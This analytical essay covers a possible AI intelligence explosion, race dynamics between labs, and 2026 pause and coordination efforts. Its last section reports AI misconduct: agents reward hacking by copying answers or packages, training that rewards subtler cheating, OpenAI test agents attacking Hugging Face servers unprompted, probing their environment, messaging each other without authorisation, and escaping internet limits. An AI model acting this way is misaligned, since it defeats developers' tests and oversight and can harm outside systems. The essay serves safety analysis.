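An r below 1 does not rule out a large speed-up. The model begins once AI is doing all the research, and reaching that point could itself cause a jump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), and an AI agent produces roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and allowing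 for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. A company with r = 0.8 might therefore speed up enormously as soon as it automated its research, then slow down over the following years.

### How much anyone knows about r

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that preliminary evidence points to a possible intelligence explosion. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

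Their figures for r come from 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for two of the three subfields are also compatible with an r well below 1.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly richer model than the one above. Software quality A improves at the rate

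dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. The ratio λ/β is r. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

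The 17-month estimate depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is strange, because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate one another's efforts, and Ord says λ is usually assumed to be at most 1. If r stays at 1.39, the same calculation gives about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 44 months when λ is 0.5. So even if r were known exactly, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

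The data behind r are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips very fast. Some of the progress credited to better software may have needed those chips. If so, r would be lower for a company that stopped adding chips. But most estimates omit improvements made after the first stage of training, and including them would raise r. Chan and colleagues list all these problems themselves.

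Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure with a different method. If progress has been steady, the return to research is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the threshold. But they also cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 2.5 times a year, for pretraining at frontier scale, to 10 times a year for the whole process, which would put the return between 0.83 and 2.1. Their measure of research effort also includes chips, and r is lower when only labour grows. A return of 1 on this measure would therefore mean an r below 1 in a company that added AI researchers but no chips.

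### Chips for experiments

The best-supported objection is that AI researchers would run short of computing power. They would have to test new training methods, and tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might mostly be waiting to run experiments. They would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

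How bad this would be depends on whether labour can replace compute. More careful researchers might, for example, need fewer experiments because they choose better ones. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using the relative prices of labour and compute at AI companies, but their estimates conflict. Labour may be able to make up for scarce chips if useful experiments don't have to get bigger as frontier models do. If experiments do have to grow, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

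Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, each 1% of the size of its largest training run. Better algorithms let each experiment achieve more with the same chips, but they do the same for the largest run, so an experiment that achieves only as much as before may no longer be a good guide to it. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest run, the company can still run only 100 a month, however many AI researchers it has.

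The reply is that small experiments are already quite informative. Researchers can predict some features of a large model from very small ones, and AI could help them predict more. This may be right, but an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. The evidence does not yet favour either side. This matters because a strong compute bottleneck would defeat the premise even if r looked well above 1 in historical data.

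A shortage of computing power could also hold back progress by limiting the gains from better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5 times. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until the company gets more chips.

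But companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs. If their stock of chips had been fixed, they would have looked for different ones. No leading company has stopped adding chips, so there is no historical case to test this against.

### The slowest step

Automated research could also stall if AI cannot do some of the work. Suppose that training a model takes two processes, each using one unit of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. As AI improves that process, the total compute needed falls from 2 units towards 1, but it can never go below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this real but temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no researcher can more than double its efficiency.

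People may still have to do the slowest step in AI development. At OpenAI, for example, agents still often fail to build training environments. The counterargument is that tasks that are hard for today's models may be easy for the next one. A mathematical study by Tom Davidson and others, which covers both software and hardware, found that progress can still become explosive if automation spreads quickly enough to the remaining tasks. This shows that explosive progress is possible, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow the rest.

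Some steps take a long time no matter who does them. A frontier training run, for example, can take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.2, the seventh doubling also takes three months. If every later doubling needed a new three-month training run, the doublings would stop getting shorter. The company would finish all ten in about 39 and a half months instead of 38, and would then keep doubling every three months, twice as fast as at the start. A minimum time per doubling would therefore prevent runaway acceleration but only slightly delay the first thousandfold improvement.

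Ord generalises the point using the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop from one AI system to its successor. He proves that capability cannot rise towards infinity by a particular date, as some models predict, unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential while capability stays finite at every date. If capability A grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A), for instance, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ruling out infinite growth therefore offers little reassurance to a regulator who has to respond to progress over the next two years.

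Companies may not need a full training run for every improvement. They can train an existing model further, and more efficient methods would shorten full runs. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how much they would help.

### Diminishing returns and physical limits

Research gets harder in most fields. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Critics are right to expect the same in AI, but r already accounts for it. At r = 1.2, each doubling still takes 78% more research than the last. The AI workforce may grow faster than research gets harder. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while Chan and colleagues estimate that, with research fully automated, even today's efficiency gains would multiply an AI workforce by 100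 in months or years.

The objection is stronger when applied to the kind of research AI does. AI agents may make the easy improvements quickly and then struggle, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues say is widely observed. The equations may also fail, because economists have tested them on growth of a few percent a year, not on anything like a sudden addition of millions of researchers. Some problems have to be solved in order, so extra researchers cannot start on the fifth step until somebody finishes the fourth.

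Limits on chips and electricity are less of an obstacle to this loop than they seem, because the model already assumes that the company gets no new chips. A shortage would keep the company from adding computing power, but would not stop it from improving its software on the chips it has. The loop is limited by how efficient software can become on a given chip. That efficiency must have a ceiling, so r has to fall below 1 eventually, but nobody knows whether that would happen after three doublings or thirty.

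Chips and power matter more to the slower, financial loop, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. This loop could add to an acceleration or even cause one by itself. It also depends on construction, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### How strong the loop is now

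Cunningham's paper tries to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The authors speak of "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI is enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first is about 1, as above. The last is about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. This means that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For the loop to keep going, those 7 points would have to roughly triple the company's research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

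The authors then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported, in a survey about Mythos Preview, that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

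The gap is wider with more conservative figures. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that works out to only 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would have to become three and a half to seven times as strong to reach the threshold. Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported a twelvefold gain, which would only just reach the threshold over 16 points. That model presumably scores well above Opus 4.8, so the gain was probably spread over more than 16 points.

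The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency is growing tenfold each year while research effort triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. The loop would then already be self-sustaining if staff were four times as productive, but not if they were twice as productive. This result requires both the highest estimate of efficiency growth and an implausibly high estimate of productivity, so the evidence still suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though the margin is too small to be sure.

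An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. An extra point may be worth much more in a model that already does much of the coding than in a weak model that barely helps a researcher. Anthropic compared its models' choices of what to do next in a research project with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests OpenAI finds them much more useful, but it also means research effort is growing faster. Unless efficiency also starts improving faster, by enough to match, the return to research is falling.

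Chan and colleagues cite this work for their statement that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold, so the two papers are not independent evidence that the threshold is near. Their statement is also somewhat stronger than what the economists say. In a research note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

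Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. Experts whom METR surveyed in August 2025 gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, given the gap in Good's argument.

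The loop might also speed up only part of what AI can do, since models improve fastest at work that a program can grade, whereas a biology experiment may take weeks to produce a result. AI could therefore become much better at AI research, programming and mathematics while improving slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a much broader acceleration. It argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that governments would face decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital minds in quick succession. That would require the acceleration to spread from AI research to laboratories and factories.

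### What a company would have to measure

The obvious test is to see whether improvements come faster while staff and chips stay the same, but the answer would come late. In the six-month example, the second doubling takes 5.3 months at r = 1.2 and 7.1 months at r = 0.8, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. The fifth doubling takes 3.8 and 12 months, a clear difference, but by then even the faster company has been accelerating for two years.

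A company could get an earlier answer from its own accounts. It would first need to work out how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given capability. Then it would need the growth of its spending, adjusted for prices, on human researchers, on experiments and on running AI models for research. Suppose staff account for 30% of research spending and double in a year, experiments account for 60% and triple, and AI models account for 10% and grow tenfold. Research effort is then growing by

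0.3 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 1.10

If the company's software became four times as efficient in that year, the return to research would be ln 4 / 1.10, or about 1.26. If it became only twice as efficient, the return would be 0.63. The calculation assumes fairly steady progress, so a company that was accelerating sharply would have to adjust it. A company that copies its rivals' ideas would overestimate the return, because some of its gains would come from their research.

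This figure covers labour and chips together. To find r for AI labour alone, the company would need to learn how far extra labour helps when chips are scarce. It could randomly assign more AI researchers to some teams and more compute to others, then compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier approach, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers achieved almost nothing without more compute, a software-driven explosion at that company would be very unlikely.

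Another trial could test the 15% threshold directly. The company would give some teams an older model and similar teams a newer one, a known number of index points apart, with equal staff and chips. If the newer model raised research output by 2% per point, the company would be far from a self-sustaining loop. At 20% per point, it would be past the threshold unless its return to research was well below 1.

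Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report the spending figures in a standard form, because outsiders cannot estimate r well without them. So far there are no public data on how much any company spends running AI models for its own research.

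## How much risk one company's speed adds when rivals are close behind

A company with a strong self-improvement loop would still have competitors. The argument's fifth premise, that the company's speed makes global harm more likely, depends partly on its third, that rivals would not keep up. If rivals stay three months behind and carry on as before, a leader that stopped completely would delay any given capability by only three months. A company must be far ahead for its speed to change the date by much more than that. Haste can also make a company careless with its own systems, however close its rivals are.

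### Whether one company could pull decisively ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder dominate the world completely. To gain one, a company would have to turn its AI into power over governments and competitors before they could copy the AI or stop the company, which takes much more than having the best model.

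Public rankings show little sign of such a lead. The top place on Epoch AI's capability index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In mid-November, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. On a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind Astra and four behind Fable. The gap between open and closed models may have grown, since Mowshowitz had still not seen an open model in the Fable class, which Anthropic introduced in June.

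Rankings of released models can miss a company's lead when its best model is unreleased. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites a statement by Amodei that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". For part of the spring, Anthropic may have been months ahead of what its rivals were selling, though they may have had unreleased models too.

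A difference in pace could also open a large gap quickly. If two companies start the year level and one moves twice as fast as the other, the faster one would end the year 12 months ahead, measured at the slower company's pace. At one and a half times the pace, it would be six months ahead.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, so its finding doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of them. A company moving twice as fast as its rivals would extend its lead by a month every month. Released models show no lead growing at anything like that rate, since OpenAI was level with Anthropic on Epoch's index two weeks after METR published.

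Followers can also catch up at lower cost by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers, or training their own models on its models' answers, a method called distillation. Amodei wants stronger protection against unauthorised distillation and model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Even a 12-month lead might not be decisive. Anthropic's estimated lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers has not given it power over China. The same gap could matter much more during an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If a rival starts the same process three months after the leader, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's at that point, and about 2.6 times as efficient when the leader finishes its tenth doubling, although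 the rival is still only three months behind. That is a serious advantage, but it falls far short of world domination. A lead would probably be decisive only if the acceleration were much sharper, or if the leader used the technology first to prevent rivals from continuing.

### How a lead affects spending on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how careful a developer would be if it cared only about the outcome of a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

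A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e measures enmity between teams, from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win and expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

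s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), that is, s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. This is the most caution it can take without letting the second team overtake it, and taking less would add needless risk.

If dropping every precaution would save a team a year, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.25. At full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster. At half that enmity, the risk is 50% with a three-month lead and zero with a six-month lead. These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

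The result complicates the fifth premise. A leader that speeds up while its rivals do not gets a longer lead and can take more precautions, lowering the risk. But the risk can rise when a follower speeds up, because halving the gap also halves the leader's safety. This holds only if the speed comes from greater capability, since a company that speeds up by dropping precautions raises the risk directly. The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, while a real company might use it to develop new products or get further ahead.

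If every company doubles its pace, the leader has half as long to test a model before a rival has a similar one. A follower that needed three months to reach the leader's current position now needs six weeks.

The model's formulas also show the effect of more teams and more information. In this example, enmity is at its maximum. Capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 2, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

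| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, which leaves less room for caution. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

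Information about teams' progress usually raises the risk, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to take chances. Taken literally, this counts against publishing how fast each company is moving, as METR did for Anthropic. But companies that know nothing about each other may assume the worst, and they would struggle to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

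In the model, the first company to finish wins the only prize. If no company can gain a decisive lead, each loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks. Companies may still take those risks if they believe a decisive lead is possible.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks to avoid falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which appetite for risk alone could not explain. However, participants put only themselves at risk.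 An AI company would also endanger other people, which gives it less incentive to be careful than the participants had, but it answers to regulators, customers and staff.

### When one developer is enough

Rivals can add to the danger even if they aren't hostile to each other. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several agents who all want the common good and can each take a risky step alone. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best for everyone, because one agent who underestimates the harm is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may well pay too much.

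Suppose that training a certain model really is too dangerous, and that each of five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The chance depends a good deal on the number of developers, and with twenty it is 64%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the programmes could train a frontier model today, but more will be able to as costs fall.

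Faster development also raises the risk, because developers face such decisions more often. Five developers who each face four decisions run the same 64% risk as twenty developers who each face one.

The errors would not be independent, because developers hire from one another and use similar tests, and so may make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance that at least one erred on a given decision would be 5%, however many developers there were. For five developers whose errors partly overlap, the chance is between 5% and 23%.

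A shared rule could reduce the risk further. If developers went ahead only when at least three of the five judged the model safe, the chance of going ahead with an unsafe model would be about 0.1%, assuming their errors were independent. But the same rule would block useful steps that only one or two developers recognised as safe. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour such conformity. That is a fair objection to applying the rule to inventions in general, but it is weaker where a mistake could be irreversible, since a good model that arrives late can still provide most of its benefits.

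### "If we stop, someone less careful leads"

AI companies often answer calls to stop by arguing that a less careful developer would take their place. In his September essay, Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, though he also calls building it too fast "reckless". He goes further in his November sequel, claiming that a careful company at the front can improve its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward.

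The argument holds only if a rival would soon build the same systems, the rival would be less careful, and the careful company's presence does not make everyone else hurry. The leading models are close to one another, which supports the first condition, at least for the next few months. The second is harder to judge from outside. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which counts against the third.

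Whether a careful company reduces risk by withdrawing from the race depends on how its rivals respond. In an example with invented numbers, the leader's system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 6% chance. If the leader withdraws and nothing else changes, the risk rises from 4% to 6%. But if the rival was hurrying only because of the leader and can now cut its own risk to 3%, the withdrawal lowers the risk from 4% to 3%. Nobody has measured how strongly one company's pace affects another's caution.

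Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's approach leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He notes that Amodei admits a company need not be in front to improve its rivals' practices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning.

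Supporters of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that supporters overestimate the benefits of winning, that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer as well, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, caution may be the best response to a cautious rival, and each side most needs assurance that the other is holding back.

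The replacement argument also supports staying in the race much more strongly than it supports any particular speed. A company three months ahead can use two of those months for safety work and still lead. The argument doesn't excuse accidents either. A rival's carelessness would not have sent OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's servers. A company that takes more care with its own systems removes a danger that its rivals do not automatically replace.

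### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy resembles the leader's rule in the race model, since Anthropic would stop only when it is far enough ahead, which makes a pause least likely when rivals are closest.

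In practice, both leading companies slowed some of their work while the race was close. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close American developers are. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, evenly matched companies take no precautions, so the delay suggests that worries about theft, reputation or the danger itself also affect companies' choices.

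Anthropic may lose less time than the delay suggests. It continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. It still concludes that Anthropic moved the date, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

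Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of that research about 15% of the time. Staff could use the previous model meanwhile, so the wait would slow development only a little. The rule may still be useful as practice, because a company that has never withheld a model from its own researchers does not know how much a wait would disrupt their work.

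OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents. It paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

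By 18 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was level with Anthropic on Epoch's index, so it had not lost its place after weeks of caution. This is evidence against the strongest version of the replacement argument, in which any pause lets somebody worse take the lead. It is weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, which no leading company has tried.

Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, endorsed Amodei's call. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

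### Attempts to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so many proposals in 2026 called for coordination. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to a summary by the think tank IFP, they claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should have the option of slowing it. The letter is notable because the signers' own employers could, in principle, slow down alone.

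In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
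3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step, giving evaluators full access, matters most for the rest because a company has little reason to slow down for a rival whose promise it cannot check. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that one company's caution can spread to its rivals. However, Mowshowitz says evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

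Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not take excessive risks to stay ahead. Two months later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common safety guidelines, because without them a cautious company would lose to competitors that ignore the risks. UA.News notes that they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the guidelines. Amodei now favours binding laws.

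On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These measures may catch careless work, but they do not by themselves limit how fast a company may develop AI.

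Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". This is the replacement argument applied to countries. Amodei partly agrees. He opposes a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

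Those two aims conflict to some extent. China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, Alberto reports. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, raised a different objection in 2025, when he called chip controls a failure and argued that they had spurred China to develop its own technology faster. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so Huang had a financial interest in opposing them. The controls may shorten the American lead if he is right, but they give American companies more time to be careful if he is wrong.

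Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make Chinese competition a fairly weak objection to a pause, and he would like Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate with China. Stopping before China agrees to do the same is riskier than a joint pause, since Chinese developers could catch up if the talks failed. The added risk depends on how long the stop lasts and how far those developers can advance without new American models to learn from.

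The widest agreement so far is a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November at the initiative of French president Emmanuel Macron. The signatories promised more independent evaluation of advanced models and better sharing of warnings about serious incidents, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. Developers also promised to provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

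Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not on the list, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting. Even if the declaration had bound Anthropic and OpenAI never to train a model that was too dangerous, the other three large American developers could still have decided for themselves. If each has the same 5% chance of error, the probability that at least one of the three would train such a model is still about 14%.

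## Loss of control over a company's own systems

A developer that wrongly judges a model safe may discover the mistake inside its own network, before customers use the model. This happened to OpenAI in July 2026, when agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face without being told to. No one was hurt. Whether a similar accident could cause global harm depends on why models behave this way and how much further a stronger model could get.

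### How training rewards the wrong behaviour

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often a simple program, scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not it was what the developers intended.

On most tasks, the easiest way to score well is to do the work. But when the grader makes mistakes, training can reward something else. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and finds a file with the answers to the tests. If it copies them and the grader awards full marks, training makes copying more likely next time. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a flaw in its testing interface,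 copied the original package and received a high reward, even though it had questioned in its written reasoning whether the rules allowed this.

A small calculation shows when training favours cheating. Say an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and earns 1 point. A cheat earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses F points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. Cheating then earns, on average,

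(1 − d) − dF

If d is 0.4 and F is 1, cheating earns an average of 0.2 points. Training then favours honesty on a task that honest attempts solve 90% of the time, since they average 0.9 points, but favours cheating on an impossible task, where honest attempts earn nothing.

A larger penalty works only on the cheats the grader catches. Suppose it catches crude cheats 90% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time, again with a penalty of 1. Crude cheating earns −0.8 on average and careful cheating earns 0.8. Training will suppress the crude cheats and strengthen the careful ones, while the company records less and less cheating.

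Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, made this problem central to three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. The published version, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), describes models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and that sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, he fears that a system could go further and start to treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

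Behaviour learned in training can also appear in situations that training never included. In August, the programmer Simon Willison argued in *My comment on Now we have a timeline* (2026) that the key to the Hugging Face attack was probably that the trouble began while OpenAI was still training a new model. OpenAI's later evidence fits his suspicion. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents probed the systems around their tasks more and more often, and training reinforced the probing. They also sent each other more unauthorised messages, which OpenAI thinks grew out of other exercises where agents were supposed to collaborate. The company says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to what happened in July, and the increase in these behaviours during training does not support a much stronger claim.

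### What speed adds

Training can go wrong in this way at any pace, but speed makes it more dangerous because it leaves less time to find and correct the fault. If thorough safety testing takes 12 weeks and a company trains a new model every six months, it has 14 weeks left to fix what the tests find. If it trains one every three months, it has one week. The company could shorten the tests, but it would then know less about each model. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thinks competition is already leading companies to put too little time and too few resources into testing, according to NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years*.

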